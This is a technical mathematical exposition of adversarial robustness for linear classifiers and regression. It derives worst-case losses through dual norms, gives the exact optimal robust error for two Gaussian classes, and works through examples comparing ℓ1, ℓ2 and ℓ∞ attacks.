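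With w, x, y and ε as above, the residual y − w·x is −1 and the ordinary loss is 1. The worst-case loss is 2.2² = 4.84 for ℓ1, 2.5² = 6.25 for ℓ2 and 3.1² = 9.61 for ℓ∞. A model that fits the point perfectly still has a worst-case loss of $\varepsilon^2\|w\|_{B*}^2$.

The maximum over a d-dimensional perturbation reduces to a maximum over one number. *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026) uses this form for the ℓ2 case, with a factor s between −1 and 1 multiplying ε‖w‖₂, to analyse how stochastic gradient descent evolves.

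### Average risk under a general norm

Scetbon and Dohmatob (2023), in *Robust Linear Regression*, average this loss over Gaussian inputs with mean zero and covariance Σ. The correct answer is y = w₀·x for some fixed w₀. The residual is then Gaussian with standard deviation

$$s(w)=\sqrt{(w-w_0)^\top\Sigma\,(w-w_0)}.$$

Expanding the square and using the fact that a standard Gaussian variable has mean absolute value √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 gives the adversarial risk:

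$$s(w)^2+2\sqrt{2/\pi}\;\varepsilon\,s(w)\|w\|_{B*}+\varepsilon^2\|w\|_{B*}^2.$$

Because s(w) is zero at the true model w₀ and the dual norm is zero at w = 0, a robust model has to balance the two. Scetbon and Dohmatob replace the constant 0.80 with 1, which turns the expression into the perfect square $(s(w)+\varepsilon\|w\|_{B*})^2$. This overstates the risk by a factor of at most 1.1124, reached when the two terms are equal. The exact risk is convex, since it averages maxima of convex functions of w, although they justify the substitution by calling it non-convex. The simpler expression is still easier to minimise because its square root is a sum of two norms.

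They then find that, for ℓ2 attacks, ordinary gradient descent, which ignores the adversary, passes near a robust model on its way from w = 0 to w₀. At some stopping time, its adversarial risk is at most 1.6862 times the lowest that any linear model can achieve, and it equals that minimum if Σ is the identity matrix. Continuing to w₀ can give a much higher adversarial risk, because w₀ may have a large norm.

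For other norms, stopping early may not help. The paper's counterexample has two features with Σ equal to the identity. The adversary's norm is √(δ₁²/m + mδ₂²), so for large m it can change the first feature much more than the second. The true model is w₀ = (1/√m, 1), and gradient descent moves in a straight line from 0 to w₀. With m = 100 and ε = 1, the lowest adversarial risk on that line is about 0.91, whereas the model (0, 1), which ignores the first feature, has a risk of about 0.036. As m grows, the ratio of the lowest risk on the line to the optimal risk tends to infinity. Rescaling the features to match the attack before running gradient descent restores the factor of 1.6862 for any ellipsoidal norm.

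Scetbon and Dohmatob also propose an estimator that works for every norm. It first estimates w₀ and Σ from data, then minimises the perfect square above with those estimates. Its risk is within a factor of 1.1124 of the optimum, plus an error that shrinks as the estimates improve. For ℓ∞ attacks on uncorrelated features, the second step moves each estimated weight towards zero by an amount inversely proportional to its feature's variance, and sets to zero any weight smaller in magnitude than that amount.

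In a follow-up with the same main title, Dohmatob and Scetbon (2023) add label noise of variance σ² and examine how much standard accuracy is lost in exchange for robustness. They show that minimising $s(w)^2+\varepsilon^2\|w\|_{B*}^2$ gives the best adversarial risk up to a constant factor, again for any norm. Near-optimal robustness is therefore achievable if the minimiser's excess standard risk compared with w₀ is acceptable. A stricter accuracy requirement needs a penalty weight below ε² and may increase adversarial risk.

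How much an adversary increases the risk of w₀ itself depends heavily on the norm. If w₀ has k entries equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0, an ℓp adversary adds ε²k^(2/q) to its risk. For k = 100, the increase is ε² under ℓ1, 100ε² under ℓ2 and 10,000ε² under ℓ∞.

### Inside the loss or outside it

The term $\varepsilon\|w\|_{B*}$ resembles the penalties that statisticians use to keep weights small. An ordinary penalty is added to the loss, as in φ(m) + λ‖w‖, while the adversary's term changes the argument of φ. As Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out for logistic regression, the adversary's term can fade away once the model classifies the data with a large enough margin, whereas an ordinary penalty remains however large the margin is.

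Suppose three training examples have margins 5, 2 and −1 under the weights (3, −4), and the adversary has an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 for each. The dual-norm term is 2.1. The ordinary hinge losses are 0, 0 and 2, and the worst-case losses are 0, 1.1 and 4.1, which sum to 5.2. The first example contributes nothing because its robust margin, 2.9, is above 1. Adding the 2.1 outside the loss for each example would instead give 2 + 6.3 = 8.3. For the hinge or logistic loss, this total is never smaller than the worst-case loss, because neither loss rises by more than the margin falls.

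The overestimate can be large enough to spoil training. Goodfellow and colleagues successfully trained networks on handwritten digits with adversarial examples at ε = 0.25, but an ℓ1 penalty on the first layer with a coefficient of only 0.0025 left the network stuck at over 5% training error. A second reason for the mismatch in deep networks is that a single perturbation usually cannot align with the weights of every unit at once.

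An outside penalty does describe a worst case, but for a different adversary. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, let the adversary divide one total budget c among all n training examples, so that the sizes of the perturbations sum to at most c. If no linear classifier separates the training data, the worst total hinge loss is

$$\sum_{i=1}^n\max\big(0,\,1-y_i\,w\cdot x_i\big)+c\|w\|_{B*}.$$

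The proof uses the fact that every w then misclassifies some example. The hinge loss of that example rises by as much as its margin falls, so using the whole budget on it raises the total by $c\|w\|_{B*}$, and no other division of the budget raises it more. In the example above, an adversary with a total budget of 0.9 would put all of it on the third point and bring the total to 8.3. If the data are separable, the formula is only an upper bound, since the adversary may have to use part of the budget before any loss rises.

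Xu and colleagues consider it too pessimistic to give each example its own full budget when modeling noise, because noise is unlikely to affect every example in the worst way at once. But robust error gives every test input its own budget, so the term inside the loss is the one that matches the threat model.

Squared loss has the same two versions. Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, treat them as the ends of one family, in which the adversary may give example i its own budget tᵢ subject to an overall limit. If every tᵢ is at most ε, the result is the adversarial regression described above. If only the root mean square of the tᵢ is at most ε, the worst average loss is

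$$\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac1n\textstyle\sum_i(y_i-w\cdot x_i)^2}+\varepsilon\|w\|_{B*}\Big)^2.$$

For ℓ∞ attacks, minimising this loss is the same as the square-root Lasso, which adds an ℓ1 penalty to the root-mean-square residual. For residuals of size 1 and 3 and a dual-norm term of 1, the average loss is 10 with fixed budgets. It rises to about 10.5 with shared budgets because the adversary shifts budget towards the larger residual.

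Adversarial regression and penalised regression can give similar answers, but they behave differently at small budgets. Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate this with a single data point for which y = 1 and ‖x‖₂ = 1, under an ℓ2 attack. The best w has the form αx with α between 0 and 1, and the square root of the worst-case loss is 1 − α + εα. If ε < 1, this decreases as α rises, so the solution fits the point exactly for every budget below 1 and jumps to w = 0 above it. Ridge regression, which adds λ‖w‖₂² to the squared loss, gives α = 1/(1 + λ), so it doesn't fit the point exactly for any positive λ. More generally, Ribeiro and colleagues prove that when there are more features than examples and the examples are linearly independent, adversarial training fits the data exactly up to some positive budget. The solution is then an exact fit with the smallest dual norm.

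The expanded loss contains the product of the residual and the dual norm. When noise increases the residuals, it therefore also strengthens the penalty on large weights, without any change to ε. For ℓ∞ attacks, Ribeiro and colleagues prove a prediction error bound in which the required ε does not depend on the noise variance. Their comparable bound for the Lasso, which adds an ℓ1 penalty to the squared loss, needs a penalty coefficient proportional to the noise level.

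### Nonlinear models

For a neural network with loss L, let g be the gradient of L with respect to the input x. A first-order approximation gives L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ. Maximising the right side over the perturbation set is the problem already solved for a linear score, with g in place of w:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_B\le\varepsilon}L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\varepsilon\|g\|_{B*}.$$

For ℓ∞ the increase is ε‖g‖₁, and the fast gradient sign method achieves it. The corresponding ℓ2 perturbation is εg/‖g‖₂, which the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists as the "Fast Gradient L₂" method.

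The approximation links vulnerability to the input dimension d. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that, for many standard architectures at initialisation, ‖g‖₁ grows in proportion to √d. If each of the d gradient entries has a typical size of 1/√d, ‖g‖₁ grows at this rate while ‖g‖₂ stays roughly constant. The proof concerns untrained networks, but the paper also reports a close empirical relationship between average gradient norms and adversarial vulnerability.

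The approximation holds for larger perturbations when the gradient changes slowly. If moving the input by a distance t in the norm of B changes the gradient by at most βt in the dual norm, the estimated maximum is off by at most βε²/2. The estimate is reliable when ε is small compared with $\|g\|_{B*}/\beta$.

The first-order estimate can fail even for a linear classifier, because the loss is curved. In the example with score 2 and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, the estimated increase in logistic loss is about 0.25, while the true increase is about 0.62. The attack direction is still exactly right, because the gradient g is a multiple of w. With the hinge loss, g is zero at a score of 2, so it gives no attack direction, although the worst-case loss is 1.1.

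A ReLU network is linear within each of many regions, but its slope can change between them. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its fast-gradient-sign version usually lie in different regions, and that the line between them crossed significantly more regions than a line in a random direction. This contradicts the method's literal assumption that the network is linear around the input, but it does not show how much the slope changes from one region to the next. Although the attack often succeeds anyway, its strength does not keep growing with the budget as a linear model would predict. The 2018 survey cites error rates of around 63% to 69% on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, for budgets from 2 to 32.

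Training on one-step attacks can make the approximation worse. A network trained this way can abruptly lose its robustness to multi-step attacks, a failure called "catastrophic overfitting". *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) links the collapse to gradients concentrated in a few coordinates and proposes an ℓp version of the sign step as a remedy. With the ordinary sign step, the same training recipe collapsed in one run in three. The sign step is poorly suited to concentrated gradients because it moves every coordinate by ε, including those where the gradient is almost zero and the first-order gain is negligible. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) attributes the collapse to the narrow range of directions that a single step can produce.

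The exact worst-case perturbation is harder to find for nonlinear models. For two-layer networks, Maurya and colleagues write the adversary's objective as a difference of two convex functions and apply an algorithm designed for that form. They state that it reaches the global optimum, but such algorithms are generally guaranteed to reach only a critical point, so the attack may underestimate the worst-case loss.

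## Exact robust error for two Gaussian classes

The robust margin gives the worst-case loss of a linear classifier on one example. The robust error also depends on the distribution of the data. For two Gaussian classes, one can calculate exactly the lowest robust error that any classifier, linear or not, can achieve.

In this model the labels +1 and −1 are equally likely, and an input with label y comes from N(yμ, Σ). The classes have means μ and −μ and share the noise covariance Σ, which must be invertible. Both are known here; learning them from samples is a separate problem. Dan and colleagues measure a vector v relative to the noise by

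$$\|v\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}=\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v}.$$

If the coordinates have independent noise with standard deviations σᵢ, $\|v\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}$ is the Euclidean length of the vector with entries vᵢ/σᵢ. Without an adversary, the best classifier is Fisher's linear discriminant, the sign of w·x with w = Σ⁻¹μ. Its error is $\bar\Phi(\|\mu\|_{\Sigma^{-1}})$, where Φ̄(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds t. For example, Φ̄(0) = 0.5, Φ̄(1) ≈ 0.159 and Φ̄(2) ≈ 0.023.

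### The robust error of a linear classifier

The classifier sign(w·x) fails under attack when the robust margin $y\,w\cdot x-\varepsilon\|w\|_{B*}$ is negative. For either label, y(w·x) is Gaussian with mean w·μ and variance wᵀΣw. The robust error is therefore

$$R_{B,\varepsilon}(w)=\bar\Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\mu-\varepsilon\|w\|_{B*}}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}}\right).$$

The numerator is the average margin minus the amount the adversary can remove, and the denominator is the noise in the score. Multiplying w by a positive number changes neither the classifier nor the fraction. The best linear classifier maximizes this fraction.

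With unlimited data, adversarial training on a smooth loss finds the same direction. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2022) proves this for Σ = I, any norm and any strictly decreasing loss, provided the classifier has no offset. Weight vectors of equal Euclidean length give the score the same noise, so among them the average loss and the robust error are both lowest where $w\cdot\mu-\varepsilon\|w\|_{B*}$ is highest.

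### The best classifier of any kind

Let z* be the point of εB closest to μ, with distance measured by $\|\mu-z\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}$. The theorem states that the lowest robust error of any classifier is

$$\bar\Phi\big(\|\mu-z^*\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}\big),$$

and that the linear classifier with weights w* = Σ⁻¹(μ − z*) attains it. If μ itself lies in εB, then z* = μ and no classifier does better than guessing. Bhagoji and colleagues first proved this with optimal transport, which also gives bounds for general data. Dan and colleagues restated it in the simpler form above. The proof has two halves.

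The first half is a lower bound for every classifier f. Pick any z in εB, and suppose that the adversary subtracts z from every input labelled +1 and adds z to every input labelled −1. Symmetry of B allows both moves. The classifier now faces an ordinary problem with classes N(μ − z, Σ) and N(−μ + z, Σ), where no classifier has an error below $\bar\Phi(\|\mu-z\|_{\Sigma^{-1}})$. An adversary who adapts δ to each input does at least as well as this one, so

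$$R_{B,\varepsilon}(f)\ \ge\ \bar\Phi\big(\|\mu-z\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}\big)\quad\text{for every }f\text{ and every }z\in\varepsilon B.$$

The choice z = z* makes the bound as strong as possible.

The second half shows that a linear classifier reaches this bound. Since the scale of w is irrelevant, it is enough to maximise the numerator of the fraction over the weights with wᵀΣw ≤ 1. The dual norm is a maximum over the perturbation set, so this is a max-min problem:

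$$\max_{w^\top\Sigma w\le1}\ \min_{z\in\varepsilon B}\ w\cdot(\mu-z)\;=\;\min_{z\in\varepsilon B}\ \max_{w^\top\Sigma w\le1}\ w\cdot(\mu-z)\;=\;\min_{z\in\varepsilon B}\|\mu-z\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}.$$

The first equality follows from von Neumann's minimax theorem, which applies because both sets are convex and the expression is linear in w for fixed z and affine in z for fixed w. The second follows from the dual-norm formula for an ellipsoid. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban, 2021) uses this argument for ℓ∞ attacks.

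One can also check w* directly. Because z* is the point of the convex set εB closest to μ, moving from z* towards any other z in εB cannot reduce the distance to μ. This gives w*·z ≤ w*·z* for every z in εB, so z* is the most damaging shift against w*, and $w^*\cdot z^*=\varepsilon\|w^*\|_{B*}$. The numerator of the fraction is then w*·(μ − z*), which equals the square of $\|\mu-z^*\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}$. The denominator is $\|\mu-z^*\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}$, so the fraction equals the value in the lower bound.

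Against the best classifier, shifting every input in a class by the same vector causes as much error as the best attack tailored to each input. The best classifier is linear, so the defender gains nothing from using a neural network.

### The adversarial signal-to-noise ratio

Statisticians measure the difficulty of the ordinary problem by the distance between the class means in units of the noise, $2\|\mu\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}$, called the signal-to-noise ratio or Mahalanobis distance. Dan and colleagues define the adversarial signal-to-noise ratio as the same distance after the adversary has moved the means together:

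$$\mathrm{AdvSNR}=2\|\mu-z^*\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}.$$

The lowest robust error is Φ̄(AdvSNR/2). With ε = 0 the definition gives back the ordinary ratio.

The ratio reaches zero when the budget ε equals $\|\mu\|_B$, the gauge of μ, because εB then contains μ and the adversary can make the two classes identical. Bhagoji and colleagues note that the ratio falls along a convex curve between ε = 0 and that point, so each additional unit of budget lowers it by no more than the previous one.

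The effect on the error rate depends strongly on how well separated the classes are. Gaussian tails fall roughly like exp(−t²/2), so the adversary multiplies the lowest error by roughly

$$\exp\Big(\tfrac12\big(\|\mu\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}^2-\|\mu-z^*\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}^2\big)\Big).$$

For an ℓ2 attack with Σ = I, the exponent is ε‖μ‖₂ − ε²/2. With ‖μ‖₂ = 2 and ε = 0.1, the error rises from 0.023 to 0.029, a factor of about 1.26. With ‖μ‖₂ = 6 and ε = 1, it rises from about 10⁻⁹ to about 3 × 10⁻⁷, a factor of roughly 290. Dan and colleagues conclude that an ε of order 1/‖μ‖₂ raises the error by only a constant factor, while a larger ε can raise it by a factor exponential in the dimension if ‖μ‖₂ is large enough.

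### Solutions for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞

When Σ = I, z* is the point of εB closest to μ in Euclidean distance. If μ lies outside εB, the best weights are μ − z*.

For ℓ2, the closest point lies on the line from the origin to μ. The best weights are (1 − ε/‖μ‖₂)μ, which point in the same direction as μ, and the robust error is Φ̄(‖μ‖₂ − ε).

For ℓ∞, each coordinate is a separate problem. The adversary moves μᵢ towards zero by ε, or all the way to zero if |μᵢ| is smaller than ε. The best weights are

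$$w_i=\mathrm{sign}(\mu_i)\max(|\mu_i|-\varepsilon,\,0),$$

an operation called soft thresholding. A classifier should ignore any feature whose mean is no larger than the budget.

For ℓ1, the adversary can change the coordinates by at most ε in total, and reducing the coordinate with the largest remaining magnitude shortens the vector fastest. The optimal shift therefore reduces the largest coordinates to a common magnitude τ, chosen so that the reductions sum to ε. The best weights are sign(μᵢ)·min(|μᵢ|, τ).

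The ℓ∞ adversary makes the best classifier rely more on the strongest feature, while the ℓ1 adversary makes it spread the weight more evenly. For example, with μ = (3, 2, 1) and ε = 1, the best weights are (2, 1, 0) under ℓ∞ and (2, 2, 1) under ℓ1. Under ℓ2 they stay proportional to (3, 2, 1).

The norm can also change which of two problems is harder. Take d = 100, Σ = I and ε = 0.1, and compare the means

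$$\mu_1=0.2\cdot(1,1,\dots,1),\qquad \mu_2=(2,0,\dots,0).$$

Both have Euclidean length 2. The signal in μ₁ is spread thinly over all hundred features, and the signal in μ₂ sits in one.

| Attack | Length of μ₁ − z* | Lowest error, μ₁ | Length of μ₂ − z* | Lowest error, μ₂ | Budget that reduces μ₁ / μ₂ to chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 0.023 | 2.00 | 0.023 | – |
| ℓ∞ | 1.00 | 0.159 | 1.90 | 0.029 | 0.2 / 2 |
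| ℓ2 | 1.90 | 0.029 | 1.90 | 0.029 | 2 / 2 |
| ℓ1 | 1.99 | 0.023 | 1.90 | 0.029 | 20 / 2 |

The ℓ∞ adversary halves every coordinate of μ₁ but reduces the one useful coordinate of μ₂ by just a twentieth. The ℓ1 adversary can reduce μ₂'s useful coordinate by 0.1, but against μ₁ it must spread that amount over a hundred coordinates, 0.001 each. An ℓ2 adversary raises the error equally for both. The problem with mean μ₁ is therefore harder under ℓ∞ and easier under ℓ1. The ℓ1 gap is small only because a budget of 0.1 is small for that norm. With an ℓ1 budget of 1, the errors are 0.029 for μ₁ and 0.159 for μ₂, which are the ℓ∞ results with the two means exchanged.

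Dan and colleagues use a more extreme pair to argue that the ordinary signal-to-noise ratio cannot measure robust difficulty. Their means are (6/√d)·(1, …, 1) and (6, 0, …, 0), and the ℓ∞ budget is 6/√d. Without an adversary, both problems have a standard error of about 10⁻⁹. The adversary can cancel the first mean completely, so every classifier has a robust error of at least 1/2 on that problem. The second problem has a robust error of only Φ̄(6 − 6/√d), which is about 3 × 10⁻⁸ for d = 100 and approaches the standard error as d grows.

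Correlated noise usually rules out a closed formula, but z* is still the solution of a convex quadratic problem. Correlation can also make a feature useful even if it carries no signal. Suppose μ = (2, 0) and both features have variance 1 and correlation 0.5. The second feature has the same mean in both classes, but subtracting half of it from the first cancels part of the noise. The best standard weights are proportional to (2, −1), and they lower the error from 0.023, using the first feature alone, to 0.010. An ℓ∞ adversary can also corrupt the second feature. With ε = 0.1, the best weights become proportional to (1.85, −0.85), with a robust error of 0.016. Once ε reaches 2/3, the best classifier ignores the second feature.

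### When one classifier is best at every budget

The fraction in the robust error formula splits into two terms:

$$\frac{w\cdot\mu}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}}-\varepsilon\,\frac{\|w\|_{B*}}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}}.$$

The first term determines the standard error, and the second is the reduction caused by the adversary. Suppose B is the ellipsoid of vectors z with zᵀΣ⁻¹z ≤ 1, which has the same shape as the noise. Its dual norm is √(wᵀΣw), so the second term equals ε for every w. The adversary therefore lowers the fraction by the same amount for every linear classifier, and their ranking doesn't change. Fisher's discriminant is then best at every budget below $\|\mu\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}$, with robust error $\bar\Phi(\|\mu\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}-\varepsilon)$. The simplest case is an ℓ2 attack on data with Σ = I.

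For other sets, the second term depends on the direction of w, and the classifier with the largest first term may lose too much to the adversary. The standard classifier remains the best robust one exactly when μ − z* is a positive multiple of μ. From the closest-point condition, this happens when

$$\mu^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu=\|\Sigma^{-1}\mu\|_{B*}\,\|\mu\|_B.$$

The left side never exceeds the right, by the definition of the dual norm. The budget does not appear in this condition, so if the standard classifier is optimal at one positive budget below $\|\mu\|_B$, it is optimal at every such budget.

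The condition holds for every μ only if B is a scaled copy of the noise ellipsoid. It requires Σ⁻¹μ to be perpendicular to the boundary of B where the ray along μ meets it, and the surfaces with that property for every μ are the ellipsoids on which μᵀΣ⁻¹μ is constant. For any other B in two or more dimensions, there is a trade-off between standard and robust error for some μ.

Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues show that, for ℓ∞ and uncorrelated noise, the condition requires all the non-zero entries of μ to have the same magnitude, even if the features have different variances. They call this "unimaginable" in practice. Both μ₁ and μ₂ satisfy the condition, which is why changing the norm changed their lowest errors but not the best classifier.

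A mean with unequal entries shows the trade-off. Suppose d = 100, Σ = I and the ℓ∞ budget is 0.1, as before, but the first entry of μ is 2 and the other 99 are 0.1. The standard classifier uses all the features, while the best robust classifier uses only the first.

| Classifier | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| Best standard, w = μ | 0.013 | 0.044 |
| Best robust, first feature only | 0.023 | 0.029 |

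The 99 weak features together provide information about unaltered inputs, but the adversary can erase all of it at once. Bhagoji and colleagues attribute such "non-robust features" to the mismatch between the adversary's norm and the geometry of the data. On this account, whether a feature is robust depends on both the feature and the threat model.

Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues also show that, for equally common classes and a small enough ℓ∞ budget ε, the standard error of the best robust classifier exceeds the minimum by at most a constant times ε². For uncorrelated noise with every |μᵢ| at least ε, this excess has a lower bound of the same order. The excess is quadratic because w = Σ⁻¹μ minimizes the standard error, so a small change of direction from there has no first-order effect. They take this to mean that nearly perfect accuracy and robustness are compatible at small budgets, and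 that practical algorithms rarely achieve what is possible.

That inference needs care in high dimension. When Σ = I, the constant contains the factor k − ‖μ‖₁²/‖μ‖₂², where k is the number of non-zero entries of μ. This factor can grow in proportion to the dimension, so the budget has to be small enough to offset it. In the example above, the factor is about 72, the upper bound on the increase in standard error is 0.043, and the actual increase is 0.010.

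### Unequal class sizes

Let π be the probability of the label +1, and let q = ln((1 − π)/π), which is positive when +1 is the rarer label. Without an adversary, the best rule predicts +1 when (Σ⁻¹μ)·x exceeds q/2. Under attack, the translation argument still gives a lower bound for every classifier. The best rule for the shifted classes predicts +1 when

$$\big(\Sigma^{-1}(\mu-z^*)\big)\cdot x>\tfrac{q}{2},$$

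and it attains the bound. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues prove this for ℓ∞ attacks and any Σ, and say that their results extend easily to other norms. Dobriban and colleagues have the same ℓ∞ rule for Σ = I, but for a general μ they show only that it is the best linear one.

The adversary shrinks the weights while the threshold q/2 stays the same, so the class proportions affect the decision more. For ℓ2 attacks with Σ = I, Dobriban and colleagues describe this effect as multiplying q by 1/(1 − ε/‖μ‖₂). The boundary keeps its direction and moves towards the mean of the rarer class. Unequal classes therefore produce a trade-off even when the perturbation set matches the noise.

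Their proof for ℓ2 uses Gaussian isoperimetry instead of translation. Among all sets with a given Gaussian probability, a half-space gains the least probability when it expands by a distance ε in every direction. They deduce that for any classifier, some rule of the form μ·x > c has standard and robust errors that are both no higher than the classifier's. Varying c alone therefore gives the best achievable combinations of the two errors.

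In their example, ‖μ‖₂ = 1, π = 0.2 and ε = 0.5. The best standard rule has its threshold at c ≈ 0.69, with a standard error of 0.112 and a robust error of 0.208. Always predicting −1 gives a lower robust error of 0.2. The best robust rule has its threshold at c ≈ 1.39, with a standard error of 0.137 and a robust error of 0.186.

In ordinary classification, equal classes are the hardest case, since any imbalance gives the classifier information before it sees x. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues find that the standard error of the best *robust* classifier can instead have a local minimum at equal proportions. When the noise is uncorrelated and all entries of μ have the same magnitude, this happens once ε exceeds half that magnitude. With a single feature of mean ±1, variance 1 and ε = 0.75, the robust rule has a standard error of 0.159 for equal classes. A 40:60 split raises this to 0.191,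 because the imbalance moves the robust threshold much further than is optimal for unaltered data. The best standard rule improves slightly with the same split, to 0.154.

Adding a third class can break the translation argument. Dobriban and colleagues study three equally common classes in one dimension with means −1, 0 and 1, variance 1 and ε = 0.3. The adversary wants to push some inputs from the middle class left and others right, which a single shift of the class mean cannot reproduce. The best rule that cuts the line into intervals never predicts the middle class and has a robust error of about 0.495, but the translation bound is at most 0.491 for any shift of the three means. (The paper gives 0.56 instead of 0.495, but that is the error of the rule that keeps the middle class.) The best thresholds can also jump when the class proportions change slightly. The adversary can push every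 input out of a middle region narrower than 2ε, so the best rule has either no middle region or one wider than 2ε. Dobriban and colleagues conjecture that interval rules are optimal among all classifiers here, but prove it only when the middle class is rare enough.

### What happens without symmetry

The two-class theorem assumes a symmetric B, but a short derivation shows that a free threshold makes the assumption unnecessary. Let B be convex, closed and bounded, and let h be its support function. The adversary's largest harmful shifts of the score are again εh(−w) for the label +1 and εh(w) for the label −1. With s = √(wᵀΣw), the errors of the rule sign(w·x + b) on the two classes are

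$$\bar\Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\mu+b-\varepsilon h(-w)}{s}\right)\quad\text{and}\quad\bar\Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\mu-b-\varepsilon h(w)}{s}\right).$$

The offset b cancels from the sum of the two fractions. If the sum is positive and the classes are equally common, the average error is lowest when the fractions are equal, which requires b = ε(h(−w) − h(w))/2. Both errors are then

$$\bar\Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\mu-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\big(h(w)+h(-w)\big)}{s}\right).$$

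The quantity (h(w) + h(−w))/2 is the support function of the set (B − B)/2, which contains every vector (u − v)/2 with u and v in B. This set is convex and symmetric even if B is not. A linear classifier with the best threshold therefore has the same robust error against B as against (B − B)/2.

The lower bound for arbitrary classifiers changes in the same way. If the adversary adds εu to every input labelled −1 and εv to every input labelled +1, half the difference between the new means is μ − ε(u − v)/2. The best achievable error depends only on that difference, so the whole theorem holds with (B − B)/2 in place of B.

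An adversary who can only brighten pixels has B = [0, 1]^d, and (B − B)/2 is the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1/2. The one-sided attack with budget ε is therefore exactly as strong as the two-sided ℓ∞ attack with budget ε/2. For the mean μ₁ and ε = 0.1, the lowest robust error is Φ̄(1.5) ≈ 0.067, compared with 0.159 for the two-sided attack. The best classifier corrects for a brightening of 0.05 in every pixel. If the threshold is fixed at zero, the classifier with equal weights has an error of 0.023 on one class and 0.159 on the other, or 0.091 on average.

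## Robust error of arbitrary classifiers

A linear classifier is enough for two Gaussian classes with the same covariance. Other data usually require a curved decision boundary, which has no single weight vector. The dual norm still determines the effect of a small attack, but it now applies to the normal vector at each point of the boundary.

### Enlarging the decision region

Let A be the region where a classifier predicts +1, and Aᶜ the region where it predicts −1. Let ρ₊ and ρ₋ be the densities of the two classes, each multiplied by the probability of its label, and write ρ₊(S) for the integral of ρ₊ over a set S. An example labelled −1 is a robust error if the adversary can move it into A. Because B is symmetric, this happens exactly when the example lies in the enlarged region

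$$A^{\varepsilon}=\{a+\delta : a\in A,\ \delta\in\varepsilon B\}.$$

In the same way, an example labelled +1 is a robust error if it lies in the enlarged complement. Morris and colleagues therefore write the robust error as

$$R_{B,\varepsilon}(A)=\rho_-(A^{\varepsilon})+\rho_+\big((A^c)^{\varepsilon}\big).$$

The norm affects robust error only through the shape of the enlarged set. An ℓ∞ adversary enlarges a square with sides parallel to the axes into a bigger square. An ℓ2 adversary produces a bigger square with rounded corners, and an ℓ1 adversary produces one with its corners cut off diagonally.

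Morris and Murray (2024), in *Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, separate the standard error from the rest:

$$R_{B,\varepsilon}(A)=R_{\mathrm{std}}(A)+\rho_-(A^{\varepsilon}\setminus A)+\rho_+\big((A^c)^{\varepsilon}\setminus A^c\big).$$

The last two terms count the correctly classified examples that the adversary can move across the boundary. Their sum divided by ε is a kind of perimeter, because for small ε it measures the size of the boundary, weighted by how much data lies near it.

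### The cost of a boundary at small budgets

Enlarging a half-space moves its flat boundary outwards. If ν is the outward normal of Euclidean length 1, the boundary moves by $\varepsilon\|\nu\|_{B*}$, since the dual norm is the furthest that B extends in the direction ν. A smooth curved boundary looks flat at close range, so each small patch of it sweeps out a layer of roughly this thickness. The layer outside A exposes examples labelled −1, and a layer of the same thickness inside A exposes examples labelled +1. If the densities are continuous, adding up the patches gives

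$$R_{B,\varepsilon}(A)=R_{\mathrm{std}}(A)+\varepsilon\int_{\partial A}(\rho_++\rho_-)\,\|\nu\|_{B*}\,dS+o(\varepsilon),$$

where dS is surface area and o(ε) is a remainder that shrinks faster than ε.

We can check the boundary integral on a half-space with two Gaussian classes. Let Σ = I, let the classes be equally common, and let the boundary pass through the origin. The exact robust error is $\bar\Phi(\nu\cdot\mu-\varepsilon\|\nu\|_{B*})$, where ν now points towards the region labelled +1. Its derivative at ε = 0 is $\gamma(\nu\cdot\mu)\|\nu\|_{B*}$, where γ is the standard Gaussian density. The boundary integral gives the same value, because each class contributes γ(ν·μ)/2 to the integral of the density over the hyperplane.

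The expansion is accurate when $\varepsilon\|\nu\|_{B*}$ is small, so it can require a much smaller ε under one norm than under another. For example, if ν points along the mean from the previous section, which has a hundred entries of 0.2, its dual norm under ℓ∞ is 10. With ε = 0.01, the expansion gives 0.0281 and the exact error is 0.0287. With ε = 0.1, the expansion gives 0.077, less than half the exact error of 0.159.

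Under ℓ2, the weight $\|\nu\|_{B*}$ is 1 for every direction. Under ℓ∞, it is ‖ν‖₁, which is 1 where the boundary faces along a coordinate axis and √d where it faces along a diagonal such as (1, …, 1). At the dimension of CIFAR-10, the exposed layer is therefore about 55 times as thick at a diagonal-facing piece of boundary as at an axis-facing piece. Under ℓ1, the weight is 1 for an axis-facing piece and 1/√d for a diagonal-facing one, so the layer is thicker at the axis-facing piece.

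The shape of a region therefore affects its robust error even when its area is fixed. The following table gives the integral of $\|\nu\|_{B*}$ around three plane regions of area 1. If the total density near the boundary is 1, these numbers are the increase in robust error per unit of budget.

| Region of area 1 | ℓ1 attack | ℓ2 attack | ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square with sides parallel to the axes | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
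| Disc | 3.19 | 3.54 | 4.51 |
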